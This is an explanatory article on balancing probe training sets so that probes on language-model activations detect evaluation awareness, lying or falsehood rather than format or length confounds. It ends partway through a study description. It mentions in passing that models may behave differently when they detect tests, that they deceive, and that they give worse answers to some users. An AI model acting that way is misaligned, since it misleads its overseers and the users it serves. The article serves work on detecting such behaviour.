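# Balanced training sets for separating a model's internal evidence from dataset confounds

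## Probes, confounds and the kinds of balance

A language model's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text. Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, on these activations to learn what information they hold, such as whether a statement is false, whether the model is lying, or whether a prompt comes from a test rather than an ordinary user. Part of the reason for doing this is that a model can give a wrong answer even when it has the information needed to give the right one. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) mention earlier work in which assistants produced more falsehoods when the prompt contained the biography of a less-educated user. A probe might flag such cases even when the output alone does not reveal them.

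To train a probe for falsehood, a researcher needs a set of true statements and a set of false ones, and the two sets rarely differ only in truth. If the false statements happen to be longer, a probe can separate the sets by length alone and look just like one that detects falsehood. Balancing the training set means choosing or writing the examples so that a confound such as length, format, topic or source no longer distinguishes the two sets. How much this helps depends on what the researcher balances and what they want to claim.

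### From activations to a score

A language model handles text in small pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a list of numbers attached to it; in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, the list has 8,192 entries. To build a probe, a researcher runs the model over a set of labelled texts, records the list at one layer (often the list for the last token) and fits a classifier that predicts the label from it. The model stays frozen throughout. The usual classifier is logistic regression, which computes

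$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ a list of weights with one weight per entry, $b$ a constant, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting means choosing $w$ and $b$ so that $p$ comes out high for positive examples and low for negative ones. An entry with weight zero has no effect on the result.

A probe with 8,192 weights can fit almost any labelling of 1,000 examples, even labels assigned by coin toss. Its score on the training examples is therefore very little evidence of what it has learned, so researchers report scores on held-out examples.

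Those scores are mostly reported as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly drawn positive example a higher score than a randomly drawn negative one, with ties counting half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, a comparison of 22 methods for detecting when a model makes things up, chose AUROC because it needs no cut-off and does not change when one class is much more common than the other. Plain accuracy does change with class balance. If 80% of the examples are negative, a detector that always answers "negative" is right 80% of the time, but its AUROC is 0.5.

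Neither number depends on the model alone. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical survey of the method, Belinkov (2021) writes the score as a function of the probe, the model, the model's training data and the probing dataset. Belinkov adds that hardly anyone had studied how the probing dataset's size and composition affect the result.

### A thousand prompts

Suppose a researcher wants a probe for evaluation awareness, meaning information in a model's activations that a prompt belongs to a test. This matters because test results are less informative about ordinary use if models behave differently when tested. The researcher collects 1,000 prompts, half of them evaluations and half deployment prompts, the kind that ordinary users send. Of the 500 evaluations, 450 are in benchmark format, such as multiple-choice items in a rigid template, and 50 are in casual, free-form wording. Of the 500 deployment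 prompts, 50 are in benchmark format and 450 are in casual wording.

A rule that uses only the format would answer "evaluation" whenever a prompt looks like a benchmark. It gets 450 evaluation prompts and 450 deployment prompts right, which is 90%. Its AUROC is also 0.90, because AUROC is unaffected by unequal class sizes but can still be inflated by a shortcut. With 250 prompts in each of the four cells, the same rule gets 500 out of 1,000 right, which is no better than chance.

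The four cells follow the design in Devbunova's *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), though format and label are less confounded in the invented counts than in common practice. In the standard training set she describes, all the evaluations come from benchmarks and all the deployment prompts come from casual chats, so the two mismatched cells are empty and format predicts the label perfectly. Her benchmark prompts were also longer, with a median of 248 characters against 113 for the raw chat prompts, so a probe could have sorted most of them by length if she had not matched the lengths first.

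In the example, the target (the property the probe should detect) is being an evaluation. Format is a confound, a property other than the target that predicts the label in this dataset. *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding in machine learning* (Chaibub Neto, 2018) gives a similar example from medicine. A disease affects men and women equally, but in the sample most of the patients are men and most of the healthy controls are women. A classifier that detects only sex will do very well on any split of that sample and will fail in the general population.

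Chaibub Neto also points out that a confound does harm only if it is linked to both the label and the classifier's input features. Breaking either link is enough to prevent this. Some adjustment methods target the link to the features, for instance by subtracting from each feature whatever the confound predicts. Balancing targets the link to the label and leaves the activations unchanged, so a researcher could still train a very good format detector on them.

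The researcher hopes to find internal evidence, meaning information about the target in the activations that does more than restate a confound. Braun (2026) uses similar wording in *Excess Separability*, which studies probes for detecting whether a model saw certain benchmark questions during training. He counts a difference between two sets of questions as evidence only if it is more than a difference in their text, because a probe will use anything that separates the sets.

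### What a high score can support

People take a high probe score as support for at least three claims, which need quite different evidence:

- the target is decodable, meaning that a probe can read it from the activations;
- the target is decodable beyond what the visible text gives away;
- the model uses the information, in the sense that it affects the model's own output.

Even a claim of plain decodability is less secure than it looks, because the label a probe learns correlates with more than one property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, argue that a successful probe shows only that the representation encodes some property correlated with the property of interest, and they doubt that probing can isolate which one. In the original 1,000 prompts, a probe would reach the same 90% accuracy if the activations encoded only format. Confound balance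 helps most directly with this claim of decodability. Once format no longer predicts the label, a score well above chance has to come from something other than format, though perhaps from another confound that nobody thought of.

The claim about going beyond the visible text needs more careful wording. A model computes its activations from the text by a fixed procedure, so in the strict information-theoretic sense they cannot contain anything about the target that the text does not. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) compares this to encryption. An encrypted document holds the same information about its topic as the readable version, but the readable version is far more useful. Similarly, a model's layers can make a property easier for a simple classifier to extract. "Beyond the text" therefore has to mean beyond what some stated kind of classifier can extract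 from the text. Such a classifier is a surface baseline, which uses the words or simple statistics of them, and never the activations. For example, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) compares its probes with rules that use only prompt length or special tokens. These baselines are rather weak, because a probe that relies on vocabulary can still beat both.

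Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's score seems the obvious comparison, but it can mislead. Suppose the activations resolved the 100 mismatched prompts perfectly and held nothing about the other 900. A probe on them would score about 55% (100 right, plus half of 900), far below the 90% of the format rule, and the subtraction would suggest that the activations add nothing. Given format and activations together, a classifier could get all 1,000 right. Hewitt and colleagues therefore train one probe on the baseline features plus the activations and another on the baseline features alone, and take the difference:

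$$\text{Perf}([B;\, h]) - \text{Perf}([B;\, 0])$$

where $B$ stands for the baseline features and the zeros fill the place of the missing activations. In the example the difference is ten percentage points, which is the whole of what format misses.

Balance on format does not settle this claim, because the words that mark a prompt as a test are still visible. The probe in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 matched pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair have the same style, length and topic, and differ only in the wording that indicates an evaluation or a deployment. This rules out many shortcuts, but a classifier that looked for words like "benchmark" or "test" could probably separate many such pairs without any access to the model.

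Showing that the model uses the information a probe finds is a further step. Belinkov notes that the probe and the model are trained separately, and that the model's own task plays no part once the researcher has recorded the activations. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, conclude that researchers should treat a probe's success as a hypothesis about what the model relies on, and confirm it by other means, such as intervening on the activations. No arrangement of the training examples can confirm it, because the probe would score the same even if the model's later layers ignored the information.

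### Label balance, single balance and crossing

"Balanced" most often refers to labels, meaning that a dataset has as many positive examples as negative ones. The original 1,000 prompts are balanced in this sense, with 500 evaluation and 500 deployment prompts, but format still predicts the label with 90% accuracy. Hussain and Kantarcioglu document the same problem in HaluEval, a widely used collection for testing hallucination detectors. Their version has 250 positive and 250 negative examples, yet a score that compares only the words of the hallucinated and correct answers, with no access to any model, reaches an AUROC of 0.98.

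Confound balance is a different condition. It requires that the label be statistically independent of the confound, so that knowing the format leaves the odds of "evaluation" where they were. Equal cells achieve this, but so do some lopsided sets:

| Training set | Evaluation, benchmark | Evaluation, casual | Deployment, benchmark | Deployment, casual | Equal labels? | Accuracy of the format rule |
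|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As collected | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 | Yes | 90% |
| Equal cells | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | Yes | 50% |
| Mostly benchmark format | 400 | 100 | 400 | 100 | Yes | 50% |
| Mostly deployment | 100 | 100 | 400 | 400 | No | 50% |

In the last two rows one format or one label dominates, but the format rule still has an AUROC of 0.5 because both classes have the same share of prompts in benchmark format, four in five in one row and half in the other. Equal cells remain the convenient choice because they give every combination of format and label as many examples as possible for a given total, whether the researcher creates them by discarding, collecting or rewriting prompts.

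When there is more than one confound, balancing each one separately can still leave a combination of them that predicts the label. In the example, prompts might also vary in length, with the 500 evaluations made up of 250 long benchmark items and 250 short casual prompts, and the 500 deployment prompts made up of 250 short benchmark items and 250 long casual prompts. Each class is then half benchmark and half casual, and also half long and half short, so neither format nor length alone predicts the label. Together they predict it every time, because all the long benchmark items and short casual prompts are evaluations and all the others are deployment prompts.

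A linear probe could not exploit this if the activations held format and length only as two separate quantities, because a weighted sum of the two cannot express "both or neither". But a model may well have activations that respond to the combination itself, such as to long multiple-choice items, and a probe could then exploit it with a single weight. A fully crossed design prevents this by including every combination of target, format and length, here in eight cells of 125 prompts each. Chaibub Neto does the equivalent for several confounds by merging them into one variable, so that three age bands and two sexes become six levels, and working within those levels. Each further two-valued confound doubles the number of cells.

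### Why the weights change

A format rule drops to 50% on a balanced set because the shortcut no longer predicts the target. This doesn't show how balancing affects a probe that can use both the shortcut and real information about the target, which is the more realistic case. We can work that case out by hand using a model with two channels, one for the shortcut and one for the real information.

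Let $T$ be the target, +1 for an evaluation and −1 for a deployment prompt, and let $C$ be the confound, +1 for benchmark format and −1 for casual. Give each its own channel in the activations, with independent noise of variance 1:

$$x_1 = T + \varepsilon_1, \qquad x_2 = C + \varepsilon_2$$

Linear discriminant analysis, a classical method for separating two groups, sets the weights to

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

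where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the mean activations of the two classes and $\Sigma$ is the covariance within a class. In words, a channel earns weight when its average differs between the classes, and loses weight when it is noisy within them. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds the same direction if both classes follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance.

In the prompts as collected, $C$ equals $T$ in 90% of cases, so $C$ averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 among evaluations and −0.8 among deployment prompts. The class means differ by 2 in the target channel and by 1.6 in the format channel. Within a class, the target channel varies only through its noise, so its variance is 1. The format channel's variance is 1 from noise plus 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 from the remaining variation in $C$, for a total of 1.36. Because the two channels do not covary within a class, each weight is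 proportional to the difference in means divided by the variance, which gives 2/1 and 1.6/1.36, or (2, 1.18).

Under confound balance $C$ averages zero in both classes. The difference in the format channel is 0, its variance is 2, and the weights become (2, 0). Nothing about the model has changed between the two calculations, and the format channel is as easy to read as before. (The classes here are not quite Gaussian, because $C$ jumps between two values. Logistic regression would settle on a slightly different number in the unbalanced case and on zero in the balanced one, given unlimited data. With 1,000 noisy prompts the weight would only be near zero.)

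The unbalanced probe is 91% accurate where format and target agree and 64% accurate where they disagree. Its overall accuracy is 89% on data like its training set and 78% on a set with equal numbers of examples in each cell. The balanced probe is 84% accurate in every cell. It therefore scores lower than the unbalanced probe on a test set that shares the confound, 84% against 89%, and a researcher who used that test to choose between them would choose the wrong one.

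A simpler probe does not avoid the problem. Nguyen and colleagues, among others, use the difference between class means as the probe direction, without correcting for covariance. In the unbalanced example, that direction is (2, 1.6), which gives more weight to format than the discriminant does.

### When a balanced probe still uses the confound

The zero depended on the assumption that the target channel carries only the target. Marks and Tegmark consider the case where the direction that represents truth in the activations is not orthogonal to the direction for some other feature, which they think may be typical of large networks. Any reading of truth then includes some of the other feature.

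If the target channel also carries format, so that $x_1 = T + C + \varepsilon_1$, the class means in a balanced training set still differ by 2 in the target channel and by 0 in the format channel. But the two channels now covary within each class, because both contain $C$, and the discriminant weights are proportional to (2, −1). The negative weight on the format channel helps because it offsets some of the variation that format adds to the target channel. Accuracy on equal cells rises from 74% with the target channel alone to 79% with both channels.

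Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor, a term that goes back to the 1940s. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives an everyday example in which a disease may depend on blood pressure and not on age, but a good predictor still needs age to correct for the normal rise in blood pressure as people get older. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives the simplest version, where one channel holds signal plus distractor, the other holds only the distractor, and the weights (1, −1) recover the signal exactly. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) shows that if the distractor enters the channels at different strengths, the weight on the second channel scales to match. The effect isn't specific to one fitting method, since *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor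 Variables* (2023) finds that in a two-feature model of this kind even the best possible classifier generally needs the feature that has no relation to the label.

A nonzero weight on a format channel therefore doesn't prove that a probe uses format as a stand-in for the target. The errors in each cell are more informative. The balanced probe with weights (2, −1) gets 91% right where format and target agree but only 67% where they disagree. It cancels only part of the leak, because full cancellation would also add the format channel's noise at full strength. Weights of (1, −1) would give 76% in all four cells, three points below the (2, −1) probe's average. Fitting to a balanced set removes the benefit of using format as a stand-in for the target, but the probe may still treat the two formats differently.

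## How balanced training sets are built and what they cost

A researcher who wants equal cells can write the prompts from scratch or repair an existing collection, such as the 1,000 prompts with only 50 in each mismatched cell. Writing from scratch gives more control over what varies. Repair keeps text that real users and benchmark authors wrote, which matters if the probe has to work on such text, but the researcher must discard prompts, do extra work or accept less stable results.

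### Writing the set from scratch

The most direct way to fill every cell equally is to generate prompts from templates. The researcher lists 250 tasks, such as chemistry questions or requests to shorten a paragraph, and writes one template for each combination of context and format. Putting every task into all four templates gives 1,000 prompts, 250 per cell. Each task occurs twice as an evaluation and twice as a deployment prompt, so topic, difficulty and anything else that depends only on the task can't predict the label.

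The templates are the weak point, because with only one per cell, a probe can learn the fixed wording of the two evaluation templates and nothing more general. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) suggests how much wording can matter. It compares 2,000 deception probes that differ in system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of a conversation), training dataset, layer and choice of tokens. The system prompt explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, and the training dataset only 2.5%. A researcher who had used one system prompt throughout would have seen none of the variation due to the system prompt. It is therefore worth writing several templates per cell and keeping some for testing.

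In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) do the equivalent with logic problems, where a model reads premises and judges whether a conclusion follows. They combine each of 30 proof structures with each of 20 topics, train each probe on 29 structures, and test it on the one left out. They also compute error bars by resampling whole structures, because items with the same structure are correlated. Prompts built from the same task are correlated too, so 1,000 prompts built from 250 tasks provide less independent evidence than 1,000 unrelated prompts.

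Matched pairs control for confounds within each example. For each of their 600 valid conclusions, Villuri and colleagues made an invalid one with exactly one change of meaning. In 527 cases the change turned a positive statement into a negative one or the reverse. The two conclusions in a pair therefore share a topic and structure and have nearly the same length. But the invalid conclusion can still look wrong even without the premises. A probe on the same model reached an AUROC of 0.962 with the premises present and 0.817 with them removed, when the model had no basis for judging validity. On negated conclusions it reached 0.933 without the premises. This signal nearly disappeared when the edit only swapped roles, so that both conclusions used the same words. The probe then scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them.

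Both members of a pair should be in the training set or both in the test set. They share nearly everything except the label, so if a pair is split, a probe that has memorised the training member's topic will tend to give the test member the wrong label, and its score can fall below chance.

Researchers can't write the pairs themselves when the label depends on what the model does. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) let a model respond to lists of tempting prompts, rated the responses for deception, and kept honest responses to match the deceptive ones within each list, so that the list no longer predicts the label. The filtered set can't show how often the model deceives, so the researchers kept a second, unfiltered set for that.

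### False answers borrowed from other items

Villuri and colleagues' second task removes the implausible-answer problem by construction. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two units up, and the model judges a statement of where the ant ends up. For the false statements, each path receives the true endpoint of another path with the same number of steps, through a derangement (a reshuffling in which no item keeps its place). Every position then occurs equally often in true and false statements, and a probe tested without the moves scores exactly 0.500.

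Two paths can end at the same point, so the researcher has to check that the borrowed endpoint is false. The researcher should also borrow only among paths with the same number of steps. Longer paths tend to end farther from the origin, so a distant endpoint after a two-step path could be recognized as false without following the path.

The derangement balances the statement alone, not its relation to the moves. If the ant has only moved left and up, an endpoint to the right of the origin is impossible, and a rule that checks directions could reject it without adding up the moves. Even with that rule available, the probe on a small model (Qwen3-0.6B) reached only 0.704 on paths of two or three steps and 0.581 on paths of four to six. Because the statement alone no longer gives away the answer, a score near chance is a credible sign that there was little for the probe to detect.

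### Rewriting prompts into the missing cells

People rarely write requests to an assistant as multiple-choice exam questions, so researchers who need deployment prompts in benchmark format usually have to make them. Devbunova used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to do this. The model first sorted each chat prompt into one of three benchmark types (general-knowledge multiple choice, school science, or arithmetic) or "other", then rewrote the prompts that fitted a benchmark type. For the multiple-choice version, Devbunova instructed it to give exactly four options and keep the underlying task the same, without adding an explanation, marking an answer or hinting that the prompt was a test.

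Some rewrites still contained answers, for instance in pre-filled "Answer:" fields. A probe trained in the standard way, to distinguish benchmark items from casual chats, classified 55–70% of the uncleaned rewrites as evaluations. After Devbunova removed the answers, the figure rose to 94–95%. Ordinary benchmark prompts don't include answers, so the leaked text probably made the rewrites look less like benchmarks. Without the cleanup, she would have underestimated how strongly the probe responded to format.

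The sorting step makes the two deployment cells differ in topic as well as format. For example, a request for a birthday poem doesn't fit any of the benchmark types, so it stays in the casual cell and never appears in the rewritten one. Using only casual prompts that the model could also rewrite would fix this, but it would make the set narrower.

*VoirDire* (2026), a method for correcting language models that grade text, treats the measured difference between an original and its rewrite as the sum of four parts: the intended change, accidental changes to the target, other accidental changes, and noise. The checks should keep the accidental parts small relative to the intended change, but don't have to eliminate them. For a probe, an accidental change to the target makes the label wrong. Other accidental changes do harm when they are more common under one label than the other, which happens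 easily when the rewriter fills only one cell.

*RATE* (2024) deals with those other changes by rewriting each response twice, first to change an attribute such as sentiment and then to change it back. It measures how the attribute affects the scores of reward models (models that rate responses) by comparing the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original text. Both rewrites have the rewriter's grammar and tone, so the effects of these largely cancel. A researcher can do something similar with a training set by sending every prompt through the rewriter, including those whose format should stay the same. The text becomes less natural, but the rewriter's style no longer distinguishes one cell from the others.

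### Discarding prompts

Subsampling needs no new text. The researcher keeps all the prompts in the smallest cell and draws the same number at random from every other cell. In the running example, this keeps 50 prompts per cell, or 200 in total, and discards 800. Format is then exactly independent of the label. The probe depends on which 50 prompts are drawn from each cell of 450, so it makes sense to repeat the draw several times and report the spread of the results.

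Subsampling to equalize labels instead of cells can hurt performance. Waterbirds, a standard image benchmark, has 3,498 landbirds on land backgrounds and 184 on water, and 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 on land. Randomly cutting the landbirds to the number of waterbirds leaves only about 56 landbirds on water. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that balancing labels this way hurt performance on Waterbirds because it discards so many of these images, while subsampling by cell worked well.

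The largest older test of how much the lost data matters is from medicine. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers on chest X-rays from pairs of hospitals with different disease rates, so the hospital partly predicted the diagnosis. They balanced each pair by discarding scans, mostly healthy ones, from the hospital with the lower rate until the rates matched. Compared with training on the same two hospitals unbalanced, balancing lowered worst-group accuracy (the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of hospital and diagnosis) in 27% of tasks. When they held the size of the training set fixed, balancing lowered it in 16% of tasks, so a good part of the harm came from having less data.

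Compton and colleagues point to a theoretical result that may explain the remaining 16%. Balancing can fail when the classifier can't infer the confound perfectly from its input. Hospital and diagnosis are independent in the balanced set, but both affect the image, so they can become dependent again once the image is known. This is the same situation as the two-channel probe that could cancel only part of a format leak. The explanation also fits the X-ray results, where balancing failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. For that diagnosis, the classifier's internal features identified the hospital least accurately (93% against 99%).

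These were whole networks trained on images, so the percentages don't transfer directly to probes. But probe training sets also lose data, and the loss is severe when the smallest cell holds 50 prompts.

### Matching on length

Length has no natural categories, so the researcher has to divide it into bins. Devbunova split the benchmark prompts into 30 bins at percentiles of their length. She then drew as many chat prompts from each bin as it had benchmark prompts, ending with 1,076 of each kind. This makes the two length distributions nearly the same, though they can still differ within a bin. These differences are largest in the top bin, which might run from 800 characters to several thousand, with most of the chat prompts near 800. Narrower bins reduce the differences but contain fewer candidate prompts. If one set has no prompts of a given length, the researcher can only drop the other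 set's prompts of that length.

Matching the prompts in one comparison doesn't match them in the others. Devbunova matched only the two cells of the standard comparison. Her rewritten deployment prompts were slightly longer because of the added formatting, and her casual evaluations were shorter because they were taken from the first turns of dialogues. When she pooled all four cells for training, evaluations were therefore shorter than deployment prompts in both formats, so length again partly predicted the label.

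Padding can match prompt lengths without discarding examples, but it can also introduce a new confound. *Rift* (2026) studies a statistic of a model's activations that distinguishes lying from honest answers but also depends on prompt length. The prompts that instructed the model to lie were longer, so the researchers put repeated "Note:" tokens in front of the honest ones until the lengths matched. The statistic still separated lying from honest answers perfectly on all 20 facts. This is a sensible control for that statistic, but it would be a serious flaw in a probe's training set, because the filler occurs only in honest prompts and a probe could learn to detect the filler. Padding both classes by random amounts would avoid this.

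### Weighting prompts

Reweighting keeps all 1,000 prompts and makes some of them count more during training. Each prompt gets the weight

$$w = \frac{P(T)\,P(C)}{P(T,C)}$$

which is the share its cell would have if target and confound were independent, divided by the share it actually has. For a prompt in a large cell this is 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.45, or 0.56. For a prompt in a small cell it is 0.25 / 0.05, or 5. The total weight in every cell comes to 250, so the weighted set is balanced.

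The weights have to come from the cells. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) distinguishes between groups defined by an attribute alone and groups defined by attribute and label together. The distinction matters in the example because each format and each label has 500 prompts, so weights based on either one alone would all equal 1 and change nothing.

A weighted set of 1,000 is worth fewer than 1,000 ordinary prompts. A formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish gives the effective sample size:

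$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum w_i)^2}{\sum w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{900 \times 0.56^2 + 100 \times 5^2} \approx 360$$

With the unrounded weight of 5/9 (about 0.56), an average over the weighted prompts is about as noisy as a plain average over 360 prompts. That is better than the 200 left by subsampling, but the effective sample size still falls by nearly two thirds.

This is because 100 prompts carry half the total weight. The evaluation class's average activation now gives equal weight to the average of 450 benchmark items and the average of 50 casual ones. If single activations have variance 1, the class average has variance ¼(1/450 + 1/50), or about 0.0056, and nine tenths of that comes from the 50 casual prompts. One mislabelled casual evaluation moves the average as much as nine mislabelled benchmark items, and a different sample of 50 casual prompts could have produced a noticeably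 different probe. Collecting more prompts for the large cells hardly helps, because the effective size can't go above 400 no matter how many are added. Adding only 50 prompts to each small cell raises it to about 655.

Weighting some examples more heavily can also fail to have any effect. A probe can usually separate 1,000 training prompts perfectly, and training can then push the loss on every prompt towards zero by scaling up the probe's weights, however much each prompt counts. The probe's final direction then depends on the prompts closest to the boundary and not on how heavily the researcher weighted them. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for data whose source predicts the label, cites earlier work in which subsampling the majority helped in this situation and upweighting the minority did not. Penalizing large probe weights restores some of the effect of the example weights.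 A probe based on the difference between class means avoids the problem because the example weights go directly into the means.

Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, worked out what happens when perfect separation is not possible. They retrain only the last linear layer of a network, which is close to training a probe on frozen activations. They balance two classes of unequal size and not the four cells of a crossed design, but the cost of small samples is similar. Let $\pi$ be the share of the smaller class and $\delta$ the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples. The usual weight for the smaller class is the ratio of class sizes, $r = (1-\pi)/\pi$. For squared loss and Gaussian data, they show that the weight that equalises the two error rates is larger:

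$$\rho = r + (r - 1)\,\frac{\delta}{2\pi - \delta}$$

With $\pi = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.2$, the usual weight is 4 and the better one is 7. If $\delta$ reaches $2\pi$, no weight equalises the errors. Subsampling raises the ratio of dimensions to examples from $\delta$ to $\delta/(2\pi)$, here from 0.2 to 0.5, and in this setting it does worse than the best weighting. Counting dimensions is not straightforward, though. In their image experiments, Stromberg and colleagues calculated $\delta$ using only the two or three directions that held 99% of the variation in the features. Using all 8,192 entries of an activation may therefore overstate the problem, but a researcher can check whether the probe separates its training set.

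Hill and colleagues found the opposite ranking on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which gender predicts hair colour. Retraining the last layer on an equal subset consistently beat weighting or repeated sampling, probably because CelebA is more imbalanced. Its largest cell outnumbers blond men 52 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 in the running example. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) similarly uses subsampling for CelebA, which has 162,770 images, because extreme weights destabilised training. It uses weights for Waterbirds, which has only 4,795 images, because subsampling would have left too few.

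Weighting is therefore the better choice for most probing datasets, which are small and only moderately imbalanced, as long as the probe has a penalty or uses class means. Duplicating the rare prompts does not avoid the drawbacks of weighting, because on average it has the same effect. It also makes the rare class look more concentrated than it is, as *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026) notes.

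A smaller gap between groups isn't enough to show that a balancing method worked. In the 3,000 simulated datasets of *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026), reweighting brought two groups' rates of missed cases closer together. But when the group with more cases was a minority, about three quarters of the reduction in the gap came from more missed cases in that group.

### Adding counterexamples

Instead of discarding or weighting examples, dataset builders can collect the missing ones. The best-known case is VQA 2.0, a dataset of questions about images. In the first version, a model could often guess the answer from the question alone. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) describes how the builders paired each question, image and answer with a second image for which the same question has a different answer. For the question "Who is wearing glasses?", one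 image might show a man with glasses and the other a woman with glasses. A model given only the question can then get at most one of the two right.

Applied to the 1,000 prompts, this means 400 new casual evaluations and 400 new benchmark-format deployment prompts, for 450 in every cell. The options compare as follows:

| Option | Prompts to write or rewrite | Prompts in the set | Effective sample size |
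|---|---|---|---|
| Subsample to the smallest cell | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Reweight | 0 | 1,000 | 360 |
| Add 50 to each small cell, then reweight | 100 | 1,100 | 655 |
| Rewrite 200 from each large cell into the other format | 400 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Add counterexamples until all cells are equal | 800 | 1,800 | 1,800 |

The first 100 new prompts clearly bring the most benefit for the labour involved. But the table assumes that new text is as good as old text and that new prompts differ from the old ones only in the intended way. If all 800 counterexamples came from one new website, for example, most casual evaluations would share a source with most benchmark-format deployment prompts. Source and format together would then predict the label, as format and length did in the earlier example.

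The X-ray experiments show how easily new data can introduce a confound. Before balancing, adding a second hospital's scans lowered worst-group accuracy in 43% of tasks, even though the test data came from the same two hospitals. Compton and colleagues found that a network could use an 8-by-8-pixel patch at the centre of the scan to distinguish two of the hospitals from the other two almost perfectly.

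### Filtering out easy examples

Unlike the methods described so far, adversarial filtering doesn't require the builder to name a confound. The builder trains a model to solve the task using any cues it can find, removes the examples it solves easily, and may repeat this with a fresh model. SWAG, a test of choosing the likely continuation of a scene, and WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, both went through such filtering. The filtered set is hard for the model used to filter it, but may not be hard for a different or stronger one. Schwartz and Stanovsky report that accuracy on SWAG rose from 59% for the first baselines to 86% for later models, and on WinoGrande from 79% to 90%.

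Filtering can also reverse the confound. Suppose the filtering model in the running example has learned only the format rule. It classifies 900 of the 1,000 prompts correctly, and removing all of them leaves 50 casual evaluations and 50 benchmark-format deployment prompts. Format now predicts the label perfectly, in the opposite direction. To avoid this, the builder has to stop removing prompts when the filter's accuracy on the remaining ones is at chance, which here means keeping 50 of the 450 prompts in each large cell. This produces the same 200-prompt set as before, but takes more steps.

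If a filter for a probe's training set uses the model's activations, it may predict the labels from the property the probe is meant to learn, and it would then remove the clearest examples of that property. A filter that uses only length, punctuation and similar statistics is safer, but it will miss any shortcut in the wording.

### Checking a finished set

The researcher can first make a table of counts for every combination of label and known confound, including each prompt's source and whether a language model rewrote it. The researcher can then train a classifier to predict the label from those confounds alone, using one that can pick up combinations of them, such as a decision tree. It should do no better than chance on held-out examples. If the set is reweighted, the researcher has to use the weights when both training and scoring the classifier.

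When texts are rewritten, it helps to measure unintended changes. *Beyond Agreement* (2024), a study of automated essay scoring, compares essays before and after rewriting on seven measures, including length, vocabulary, sentence complexity and error density. For each measure it computes Cohen's $d$, the difference in means divided by the pooled standard deviation. It also compares embeddings (numerical summaries) of the two texts to check whether the content survived. Reading a sample is still necessary, because a leaked answer might barely affect any of these numbers.

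If each example has parts, such as premises and a conclusion, the researcher should run the probe with one part missing. Villuri and colleagues ran theirs without the premises, and also with premises from another item, which keeps the input looking normal. The probe scored 0.817 without premises and 0.828 with the swapped ones, which confirms that much of its signal came from the conclusion.

Text classifiers can catch shortcuts that nobody listed. *Structured but Silent* (2026), which probes for the capabilities that a query requires, uses three text classifiers, based respectively on single words, short word sequences and sentence embeddings. On the ordinary test set, they got 83–86% of queries right, compared with 94% for the probe on Llama 3.1 8B. On 220 queries with deliberately misleading wording, they fell to 36–39% and the probe fell to 60%. The probe's lead grew, but its 34-point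 drop suggests that it had used some of the same cues, unless those queries were harder. When a text classifier does well, the researcher should check which words it relies on, because words like "benchmark" may be part of what makes a prompt an evaluation.

Shuffling the training labels is a common check with a narrower use. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes it to test whether a score depends on the real link between labels and activations. A score well above chance after shuffling suggests an error in the procedure. A score at chance gives no evidence about confounds, because shuffling also breaks the link between format and label. The original 1,000 prompts would therefore pass this check.

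## The case for balancing: a crossed design changes what a probe learns

A probe uses whatever predicts the label, so people who rely mainly on balanced training sets train it on data where the confound does not predict the label. In the two-channel calculation, this reduced the weight on the format channel from 1.18 to zero.

A researcher can balance a training set without knowing how the model represents format, or at which layer, because balancing only involves choosing examples. Collecting more confounded data doesn't remove the shortcut, since a million prompts in which format and label agree 90% of the time favour it just as a thousand do. A crossed set is also a demanding test, because a probe that follows format will fail in the two mismatched cells.

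### Context crossed with format

The clearest demonstration is the evaluation-awareness study by Devbunova. She asked whether probes respond to a prompt's context (whether it serves to test the model or to help a user) or only to its format. She used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and filled the four cells from these sources:

- Benchmark-format evaluations came from MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems).
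- Casual evaluations were opening lines from MuTual, a benchmark in which a model reasons about everyday dialogues.
- Casual deployment prompts were first messages from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between users and a chatbot.
- Benchmark-format deployment prompts were ShareGPT messages that DeepSeek-V3 had rewritten as benchmark items.

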